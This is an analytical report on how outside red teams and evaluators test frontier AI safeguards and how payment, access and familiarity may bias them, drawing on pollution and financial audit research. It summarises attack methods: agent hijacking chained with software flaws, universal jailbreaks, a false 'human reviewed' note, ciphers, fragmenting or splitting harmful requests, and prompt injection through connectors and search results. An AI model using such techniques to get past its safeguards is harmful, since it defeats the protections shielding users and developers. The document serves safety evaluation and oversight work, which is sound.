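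Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. It also intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in demand for them. Still, its proposal has a practical advantage over late testing because evaluators can work while training continues, so a developer need not delay a release to wait for them. Apollo Research (2026) also sees evaluation awareness as a reason for white-box access.

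Charnock and colleagues list five benefits of embedded assessment. Evaluators can work with sensitive systems under stronger physical security, examine risks that arise from how a developer uses AI internally, and follow up unexpected findings with the staff and documents at hand. They can also help find and repair weaknesses before they cause an incident, and investigate sooner after one because they already know the systems and have agreed terms of access. METR's tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic, the first such assessment, found several previously unknown weaknesses.

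Getting these benefits takes staff time on both sides. Charnock and colleagues accept that an embedded assessment may slow or displace other work, and they suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company to reduce the burden.

### From discovery to repair in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent can operate a computer for a user, including on websites where the user is logged in. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in it. OpenAI had given the team early access, which helped them understand how the system worked. They later attacked the released product.

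CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, both of a kind that exists in ordinary software, and used the agent to help find them. It at first thought that neither was any use to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined the two with an agent hijacking attack, which makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The full sequence worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other sites.

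CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day. This is a single case that OpenAI chose to publicise. Programmers can sometimes correct an ordinary software flaw with a few lines of code, but a filter that misses a whole family of jailbreaks may need new training data. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI then attacked the repaired product, so it is unclear whether anyone confirmed within that day that the fix worked.

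In 2026, UK AISI needed six hours to develop an attack that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version.

Quick repairs also allow more rounds of testing before a release. Suppose Larkfield has twelve weeks, and in each round Tern finds 30% of the remaining weaknesses it can find. If they complete a round every week, 1.4% of those weaknesses will remain (0.7¹²). If reports and approvals stretch each round to four weeks, 34% will remain (0.7³). In practice, weaknesses get harder to find once the easy ones are fixed, so the true gap would probably be smaller, but faster rounds would still leave fewer weaknesses.

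### Joint testing since 2025

The two companies' accounts describe long-running work with CAISI and UK AISI, mostly on *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds later results from UK AISI and four private red-teaming organisations.

| Test | Special access | What the testers found | Repair |
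|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies, the monitor's reasoning | Enough flaws for more than a dozen detailed reports | Repeated rounds from May to August |
| CAISI and UK AISI on Anthropic's jailbreak filters, 2025 | Unreleased safeguards, unprotected models, design details, known weaknesses, filter scores | A range of flaws, including several universal jailbreaks | No repair times given |
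| Four private organisations on GPT-5.6, 2026 | The monitor's reasoning, live filter labels | Jailbreaks; no number given | All repaired before launch, about five weeks after testing began |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.6, 2026 | The monitor's reasoning, live filter labels, exact policy wording | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked on the specific jailbreaks reported; UK AISI expects to find similar ones |

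OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week in 2025, and Anthropic kept daily channels open with its testers during critical phases. OpenAI changed its software in response to some reports, and changed how it enforced its policies or trained its filters in response to others. It also built special configurations for UK AISI when a result suggested something new to test.

Some of the flaws in Anthropic's early filters were surprisingly simple. Testers could get past them by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. Other attacks used ciphers or broke harmful text into harmless-looking fragments. Anthropic patched the false-note weakness. But the testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. This exposed a fault in the design, and the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

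*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), a later outside study, offers a rough check on such repairs. It used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful goals, and a panel of three AI judges checked each apparent success. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the attacks that still succeeded adapted to the model's answers. One would expect this result if Anthropic had repaired the weaknesses to disguised requests that its government testers had found. But it is weak evidence that the collaboration helped, because Anthropic had also trained new models in the meantime.

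After more than a year of joint work with OpenAI, UK AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, apparently without making it less capable. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought in 2025 that the biological safeguards had become substantially stronger. Together, the results show that a long collaboration can produce many repairs without stopping a skilled attacker from getting past the safeguards. They don't show that safeguards got worse, because they concern different subjects and different models.

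Timing also affects the value of the work. In September 2026, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong notes that UK AISI might still find problems in a later review, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

### Automated attackers inside the companies

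Larkfield doesn't need Tern for every round, because it can have a program attack the assistant day and night. Google runs automated attacks continuously against Gemini, and OpenAI has built automated attackers for its browser agent and for GPT-5.6. A company that automates its attacks controls both sides, so it can give the attacker any information it likes and fix the weaknesses it finds without waiting for a report.

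For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time searching for universal jailbreaks, equal to about 80 years on a single chip of the type it uses as a reference. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the attacker had to get past the safeguards across hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks, and none after OpenAI added further protections.

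That zero comes from a static evaluation, in which OpenAI reran an attack it already knew. OpenAI reports in the same system card that UK AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks. Someone who saw only the fall from 10% to zero could easily think OpenAI had solved the problem.

OpenAI's figures for prompt injection through outside tools also come from known attacks. The first column covers attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services, and the second covers stronger attacks in search results and the output of software functions.

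| Model | Connector attacks resisted | Search and function attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

The connector test can't measure further improvement, although new attacks may still succeed. OpenAI therefore also uses GPT-Red, the automated attacker that Wallace and colleagues described. GPT-Red was trained by playing against defending models, and it searches for new strategies instead of repeating a list. OpenAI counts GPT-Red's successes per attempt, not per goal.

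OpenAI used both approaches with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company reran jailbreaks from earlier tests to make sure they still failed, and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. It calls Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no success rates for those rounds. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share Astra failed to refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. How much of this gain would hold against a new attacker depends partly on how closely Astra's training resembled the test.

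A company that attacks its own models also has to keep improving the attacker. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, weaker Gemini models failed against Gemini 4 Argon, and they would have kept failing if the test had run every day.

### Who wrote the accounts

Most of what the public knows about these gains comes from the companies whose products the testers attacked. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI provided deep access, but refers readers to the companies' posts for details of the work. NIST, which houses CAISI, does the same. OpenAI also reviews and approves what its third-party assessors publish, although its terms with governments may differ.

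The companies have reasons to publicise collaborations that went well, although OpenAI also published a bad result, UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6. Both companies gave only selected examples of flaws in 2025, and neither published a full list with the date of each report, repair and retest. Without such a list, readers can't tell whether a repair time of one business day was typical or exceptionally short.

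Even if these accounts were completely candid, they would not show how much the close contact contributed. While UK AISI was attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI was also running other internal and external tests, totalling more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. Any of that work could have improved the safeguards. None of the accounts compares an integrated team with an equally skilled separate team given the same hours and the same safeguards to attack. They show that attackers and defenders working closely can find and repair serious flaws, but not how many of those flaws a more distant team would have missed.

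### Whether briefed attackers stop looking elsewhere

A briefing could make an attacker worse, even though the attacker is free to ignore it. Tern has limited hours, and Larkfield's documents will influence how Tern uses them. The documents describe the threats that Larkfield has already thought of. After six months of weekly meetings, Tern's staff may worry about the same threats as Larkfield's staff and stop trying anything else.

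Working closely with defenders may narrow attackers' ideas, but this is a conjecture. None of the accounts of joint testing measures whether it happens, though some describe conditions in which it could. OpenAI prefers to bring back the same red teams for successive launches, partly because they learn its categories of harm and don't have to start from scratch. Anthropic gave its testers lists of prohibited requests and known vulnerabilities, and found that this helped them target valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". A blind search wastes a lot of time, but it may also lead testers to areas that nobody at Anthropic considered valuable. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts the deep knowledge of internal teams with the fresh perspectives of outsiders, but doesn't say how long outsiders keep those perspectives.

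CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent could support either side. For a while, the team believed that the product's protections made the two vulnerabilities it had found useless. A team that trusted the design a little more might have stopped there. But CAISI continued, and its knowledge of how the system worked may have helped it get past the protections.

Briefings could also broaden attackers' ideas. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators who know the results of internal tests can concentrate on what those tests left out. UK AISI did not run out of attacks on GPT-5.6, even though it had OpenAI's exact policies, which is evidence against a severe loss of ideas. However, UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks similar to the ones it had reported, and a team can keep succeeding with one family of attacks while neglecting others.

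An invented example shows when this drawback would matter. Suppose that Larkfield's assistant has 100 weaknesses. After a briefing, Tern can think of only 60 of them, but each week it finds 30% of those 60 that are still left. An unbriefed team can think of 80 but finds only 10% of those left each week. Larkfield repairs each weakness as soon as a team finds it.

| Time | Weaknesses left with the briefed team | Weaknesses left with the unbriefed team |
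|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 61 | 78 |
| 12 weeks | 41 | 43 |
| 24 weeks | 40 | 26 |

The briefed team is a much better choice for a short test, but in this example it falls behind after about three months. The team could not tell this from its own results. By week 12 it would have found nearly all of the 60 weaknesses it could think of, so its attacks would almost always fail even though 41 weaknesses remained.

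Tern could look for signs of this by recording whether each successful attack is of a type that was on Larkfield's list when the work began. If Tern starts to find few attacks from outside the list, Larkfield may have few such weaknesses left, or Tern may have stopped looking for them. If an unbriefed tester still found them easily, that would show that Tern had stopped looking.

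## How payment and familiarity affect auditors' reports

Even if Tern keeps looking everywhere, it might play down a serious weakness it finds, because it wants another contract or because its staff have come to trust the people at Larkfield. Red teaming of AI systems is too new to offer much evidence on this. But researchers have long studied the same problem in auditors, who also judge the organisations that pay them.

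### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The rules looked strict on paper, because the regulator could take away a dishonest auditor's certificate and no audit firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

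Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this system was largely corrupt. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to use private auditors. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years:

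- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central fund instead of from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

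Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks on plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat checks showed that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat checks. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, but some auditors still reported falsely. Under it, auditors placed 39% of plants in the narrow band for particulates, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

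Plants knew when auditors would visit but not when checkers would, so some may have run more cleanly on audit days. This could explain part of the gap without any dishonesty by auditors, but it can't easily explain why so many readings fell just below the limit, or why fees were too low to pay for the measurements. Plants under the new system also had at least as much reason to clean up for a visit.

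Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarged the effect. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

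Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the repeat checks together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus started a year later, and reported pollution at these plants then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so this estimate depends on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed.

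Duflo and colleagues doubt that some parts of the reform would have worked alone. Without checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, those known to be lenient would still have won customers. Under the old system, a three-year limit on each relationship did not keep auditors honest while plants could choose and pay them.

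### Selling advice to an audited company

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its business, and the company usually pays them too. The economist Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality in 1981 as the probability that an auditor both discovers a serious misstatement and reports it. That probability is a product:

P(discovers and reports) = P(discovers) × P(reports, once discovered).

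Suppose an auditor without close ties to a company discovers 60% of its misstatements and reports 95% of those, or 57% overall. An auditor who knows the company well might discover 80% but report only 70% of those, or 56% overall. Both report nearly the same share of misstatements, but the first is limited mainly by a lack of knowledge and the second by a lack of independence.

Advising a client can affect both probabilities. Audit firms also sell tax advice and other consulting, often at higher profit margins than their audits. In *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality*, Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023) describe the worry that an auditor will give way to managers to keep this income, or become too sympathetic to them after working closely together.

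The opposing argument is that consulting teaches an auditor how the client's business and controls work, which helps the auditor find errors. Accounting researchers call this *knowledge spillover*. However, the same knowledge can make future audits cheaper, so the auditor makes more profit from the client and has more to lose by upsetting it.

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the U.S. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which restricted what auditors could sell to the public companies they audited. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, implemented these limits in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003). According to the legal website FindLaw, the rules bar ten categories of service, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets and taking over a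 client's internal audit. Auditors may still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the audit committee of the client's board approves them in advance. The Act also requires audit firms to replace the lead partner on an audit after five years, though the company can keep the same firm.

The European Union has its own list of services that auditors may not provide to audit clients that are banks, insurers or listed companies. It also caps an auditor's fees for other services to such a client at 70% of its average audit fees from that client over the previous three years.

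### Studies of advisory fees

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* describes an influential 2002 study by Frankel and colleagues of 3,074 American companies outside the financial sector, which had just begun to disclose what they paid their auditors. Companies that paid their auditors more for services other than auditing tended to have larger *discretionary accruals*, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' accounting judgements. They were also more likely to beat profit forecasts by a small amount. Both can be signs that managers are manipulating profits and the auditor is letting them.

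Other researchers soon disputed this. In another American study, Ashbaugh and colleagues (2003) found that companies with higher advisory fees had larger accruals overall, but not larger profit-raising ones, and were no more likely to meet forecasts. Chung and Kallapur (2003) found no link with accruals. In Britain, Ferguson and colleagues (2004) linked advisory fees to worse audits, but Antle and colleagues (2006) linked them to better ones.

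Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies from 1985 to 2022 and found no clear evidence that advisory fees harm actual audit quality. But most studies found that investors and other users of the accounts thought less of audits by firms that also earned such fees. An evaluator with close ties to a developer could similarly lose public trust, even if its reports were accurate.

The type of advice may matter more than the total fee. Kinney and colleagues (2004) studied restatements, in which a company corrects accounts its auditor has already approved. Restatements are rare, but they are among the best public signs of a failed audit.

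| Service bought from the auditor | Link with restatements | Treatment under the 2003 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Designing financial computer systems | None found | Barred |
| Internal audit | None found | Barred |
| Tax advice | Fewer restatements | Allowed with approval |
| Services the company did not specify | More restatements | Depends on the service |

This study found no sign of harm from two of the services that the rules barred. A later review, *Determinants and consequences of auditor‐provided tax services*, concludes that American studies support knowledge spillover from tax work but that results elsewhere are mixed. In *Tax Consequences of Auditor-Provided Tax Services Prohibition*, Gabrielli, Vito and Greco (2025) found that the European limits had some negative effects on companies' tax outcomes, which they attribute partly to lost knowledge. The effects were weaker when the auditor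 specialised in tax or in the client's industry.

Causholli and colleagues (2014) studied a situation closer to Tern's, because they looked at the fees that auditors later earned from a client. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, clients that later bought more services from their auditor showed signs of more profit manipulation, but this link disappeared after the Act. Auditors may therefore be more lenient when they hope for future work, and the Act may have reduced the temptation. However, the researchers found no link between future fees and restatements, and the Act also changed much else about auditing.

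Unlike the Gujarat trial, these studies did not include repeat audits, so the researchers had to judge audit quality from the finished accounts and the auditor's opinion, which can be misleading. If an auditor's advice helps a company fix its accounts before the audit, the auditor will rightly have less to criticise but may look lenient in the data. Companies also chose how much advice to buy, and those that bought more may have differed from the rest in other ways. The conflicting results are therefore weak evidence that advice is harmless, especially since studies of American companies after 2003 cover only the services that remained legal.

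### Long relationships and rotation

Familiarity could affect an auditor even if the auditor sells no advice. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) sets out the arguments for and against forcing companies to change auditors. Supporters say that an auditor who works with the same managers for years starts to trust them too much, while a new auditor may notice what the old one had stopped questioning. They add that the departing auditor may take more care in its last year because a successor will examine its work. Opponents reply that a new auditor misses errors while learning the business, and that an auditor who knows it must leave has less reason to learn.

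Many American studies have found that audits are better, with fewer cases of fraudulent reporting, when auditors and clients have worked together longer. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, show why this may have little to do with the length of the relationship. If well-run companies kept their auditors for ten years and had serious errors in 2% of their accounts, while troubled companies changed auditors every two years and had such errors in 8%, long relationships would look better even if no audit improved with time.

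Two studies did not find that audits get worse the longer a company keeps the same audit firm. Zhou and colleagues followed the same pairs of companies and audit firms over the years and found no evidence that audit quality changed in either direction. Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, instead used an economic model of competition between audit firms and estimated that longer relationships make audits cheaper and better.

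Replacing only the lead partner preserves more of the firm's knowledge. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied a large sample of American public companies from 2008 to 2014. On average, they found that audit quality did not decline over a partner's term and that bringing in a new partner had little benefit. After a mandatory rotation, audit hours rose and fees fell, and both changes reversed over the new partner's term. Firms also prepared for the handover by "shadowing", which may help explain why rotation made so little difference to quality.

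Rules that force a company to change its whole audit firm have had different results in different countries. Italy has required this since 1975, and studies generally found that it helped audit quality or had no effect. In one study, quality improved only for companies whose auditor was not one of the four largest firms. South Korea required it from 2006 to 2010, and studies found that quality fell under the rule and improved after the country abolished it. Of the 128 studies of partner and firm rotation Florio reviewed, 43 were favourable to rotation, 41 unfavourable, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. A newer general review of audit quality by Vortelinos and Papaioannou also finds no simple effect of tenure or fees.

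Just telling the public how long an auditor has worked for a client may have some benefit. *Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* (2025) reports some evidence that American audits improved after the regulator made auditors disclose this. The improvement was not clearly greater for auditors who had worked for their clients a long time, so it may have come from auditors generally expecting more scrutiny.

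These results give little reason to assume that Tern will become lenient just because it has worked with Larkfield for several years. But they come mostly from auditors who face inspections and legal duties. The Gujarat auditors had weaker supervision, and dependence had a large effect on their reports.

### Judging one's own work

An auditor who helped design something and later has to judge it faces what accountants call a *self-review threat*. For example, a firm might install a client's accounting software and later have to decide whether the software records sales correctly. The United States prevents this by banning auditors from designing a client's financial systems.

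Evidence on self-review is also mixed. American insurers must estimate how much to set aside for future claims, and some bought actuarial services from their own auditors. Gaver and Paterson (2014) linked these purchases to lower audit quality, as measured by the insurers' reserves. But Prawitt and colleagues (2012) found a lower risk of misleading accounts where the auditor had also done internal audit work.

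De Simone and colleagues (2015) found that American companies that bought tax services from their auditors were less likely to disclose a serious weakness in their internal controls. They concluded that these companies had improved their controls in time, so there were fewer weaknesses to disclose. Such findings can easily be misread as a sign that auditors overlook faults in systems they have advised on.

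Red teams can also end up testing their own advice. Suppose Tern gets past Larkfield's filter by splitting a forbidden request across several messages, and recommends that the filter read the whole conversation. Larkfield builds this and asks Tern to test it. If Tern can't break the new filter, the filter may be good, or Tern may have tested it less thoroughly because it didn't want to find that its advice was wrong.

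Tern could also fail because it has run out of ideas, regardless of pride or money. For example, there might be ten ways to get past a filter that reads whole conversations. If Tern thought of six of them when it made its recommendation, and Larkfield blocked those six, Tern will find none of the remaining four unless it has a new idea. Another team that has a 60% chance of thinking of each one, independently of Tern, would find 2.4 of the four on average. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because red teams learn from one another and tend to miss some of the same things.

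Still, Tern knows exactly how the repair should work, which can help it find faults. Nasr and colleagues noted the same advantage in people who propose defences. It therefore makes sense for Tern to attack the new filter. If the attack succeeds, Larkfield has learned something useful, but if it fails, that is weaker evidence that the filter works than a failure by an equally skilled team that had no part in the design.

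It is unclear how much advice a tester can give before becoming a designer. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had to recommend improvements in every audit. If Tern only handed over its successful attacks and Larkfield worked out the repair, Tern would have no design of its own to defend. Tern might still share some of Larkfield's blind spots, since both would be thinking about the same few attacks.

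### How far the comparison goes

The Gujarat auditors measured pollution against a fixed legal limit, and a second team could repeat the reading at the same chimney a few days later. Accountants also work from settled standards, though they need more judgement. A red team has to invent much of its test. If another team breaks safeguards that Tern could not, Tern may have been lenient, but it may also have been unlucky or less skilled. Kurakin and colleagues' weaker attacking models also failed, and a wish to keep a contract can't have been the reason.

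Repeat checks would therefore be less effective against a lenient red team than against a dishonest pollution auditor. They work best on attacks the team reports as successful, because someone else can try to reproduce those attacks. Even then, an honest report may fail the check. Jain and colleagues found that some successful attacks don't work when replayed.

A red team can also be lenient without lying. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to please a polluting factory had to report a false number. Tern could just choose easier attacks or stop a week early, and its 6% would still accurately record the attempts it made. Its staff might not realise that they had held back. A bonus for accuracy would not prevent this, because every figure in the report would be accurate. The bonus that Clymer and colleagues suggest for breaking safeguards would reward effort more directly, but it could also encourage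 Tern to report many trivial weaknesses.

Knowledge of the specific system may matter more in red teaming than in either kind of audit. An experienced accountant with a new client already knows the accounting rules, but a new red team may have to learn how Larkfield's filters work before it can design good attacks on them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors stay longer than a year when learning about a client is costly. But Larkfield may replace its model and filters several times in the five years that an American audit partner can serve, which would make some of Tern's knowledge out of date.

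Under DeAngelo's formula, rotation makes up for this loss of knowledge only if the new team reports a large enough share of what it finds. Suppose Tern finds 80% of the weaknesses in Larkfield's safeguards but reports only 60% of those, so 48% of all the weaknesses reach the report. A new team that found only 50% would have to report 96% of what it found to match Tern.

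## How AI evaluators are funded, staffed and regulated

The polluting factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors. AI developers also choose their evaluators but don't always pay them. METR refuses developers' money, while Apollo Research asks for it.

### Donations, fees and free tokens

METR is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and UK AISI. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It has never taken funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones.

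METR does accept what it calls significant free tokens. Developers charge for their models by the token, so these are effectively free computing credit. METR uses them for evaluations and for other research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew them could disrupt work unrelated to testing that developer. METR's account of its funding doesn't give the tokens' value, so outsiders can't judge how much METR would miss them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic paid nothing for METR's assessment of it in the autumn of 2026 but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

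Apollo Research thinks evaluators should earn fees, as assessors do in older industries. Under the policy in its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It rejects payment that depends on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation.

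Both policies remove the crudest incentive, a reward for a good result. Apollo Research still loses income if a client doesn't return. METR has no fee to lose, but it depends on donations, which can be hard to plan around. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR sought funding for three main lines of work, each of which could use about $5 million in 2026.

Other kinds of organisation are now entering the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the company's evaluators, and reports early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. A large consulting firm may have many other dealings with AI companies, so it resembles accountants who sell advice to the companies they audit more than it resembles METR.

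### The next invitation

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access to the model. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Government evaluators have the same problem where testing is voluntary, as UK AISI found with Claude Mythos 5.1.

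Suppose Larkfield invites Tern back each year with a probability of 90%, and never again after skipping a year. Tern can then expect nine more assessments on average (0.9 / 0.1). If a harsh report lowers the chance of the next invitation to 60%, and the chance returns to 90% for later years, Tern can expect only six (0.6 / 0.1), a third fewer.

If Tern had the same arrangement with five developers, it would lose three of its 45 assessments. Working with several developers therefore gives an evaluator some protection, though less if the other developers read the harsh report and become wary too. METR, for example, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

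Tern's staff might soften a finding even without a financial motive. They may sincerely believe that their work makes a catastrophe less likely, and that they can do more good by seeing Larkfield's next model than by insisting on a blunt sentence about this one. A fixed fee, or no fee, would not change that reasoning, which may be strongest in people who care most about safety.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of July 15, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. The same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found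 most informative.

METR published both while it had unusually deep access to Anthropic, and it presumably hoped to keep that access. This is some evidence that the wish for future access has not silenced METR, but it is limited because readers can't see any criticism METR may have softened or dropped, and because METR's main conclusion about present danger matched Anthropic's.

### The conditions in AEF-1

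Evaluators have written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that promotes independent evaluation, has a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which covers independence, access and transparency. Staff at METR, one of the evaluators that apply the standard, helped write it.

AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for evaluators to answer about their own work. Its terms on independence include the following:

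- **Control.** The developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Ownership.** The evaluator must disclose equity stakes, including a stake that the developer's competitor holds in the evaluator.
- **Employment.** The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation is also working for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.
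- **Other conflicts.** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation.

The first of these limits who may do an evaluation. The rest mainly let readers decide how much to trust it, so an evaluator could fully disclose a serious conflict of interest and still do the evaluation.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want evaluators inside AI companies to refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings. They also say that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, or have other significant business with them. If Accenture has other significant business with Anthropic, that would matter under the last condition.

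The signatories also address evaluators' concern about being invited back. They want companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and they call for funding that evaluators can be confident will continue. The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of terms that should be standardised and enforced, and names METR, SecureBio and the non-profit research lab Transluce as early adopters. Adoption of AEF-1 is voluntary for now.

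### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these evaluators are much less independent than they appear. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three.

One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

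Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to a charity with ties to BP and Shell that funds those companies' inspectors. He also applies METR's own test to the field. Under METR's policy, staff list every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would trust the assessment materially less. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He considers this reply irrelevant because he objects to the structure and how it looks to the public, regardless of anyone's intentions.

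People involved with the Forum responded to this post by referring Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. After reading it, he published a second post on December 3, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). In it, he complains that the standard ignores what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and around a third are to its authors' own work.

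His simplest complaint is that AEF-1's employment question covers only the present. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 doesn't explicitly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator, is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, can't deal with the lure of future access, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and starts an evaluation group with money from his father's charity. His father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at the company for four times his salary. Bak-Coleman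 says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this.

He also gives four real cases.

| Evaluation | The tie | How AEF-1 treats it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job | METR answered "No" to the question on simultaneous employment |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026, which covered OpenAI | Tom Cunningham, whom the report credits, had left OpenAI the year before | The question doesn't cover past jobs |
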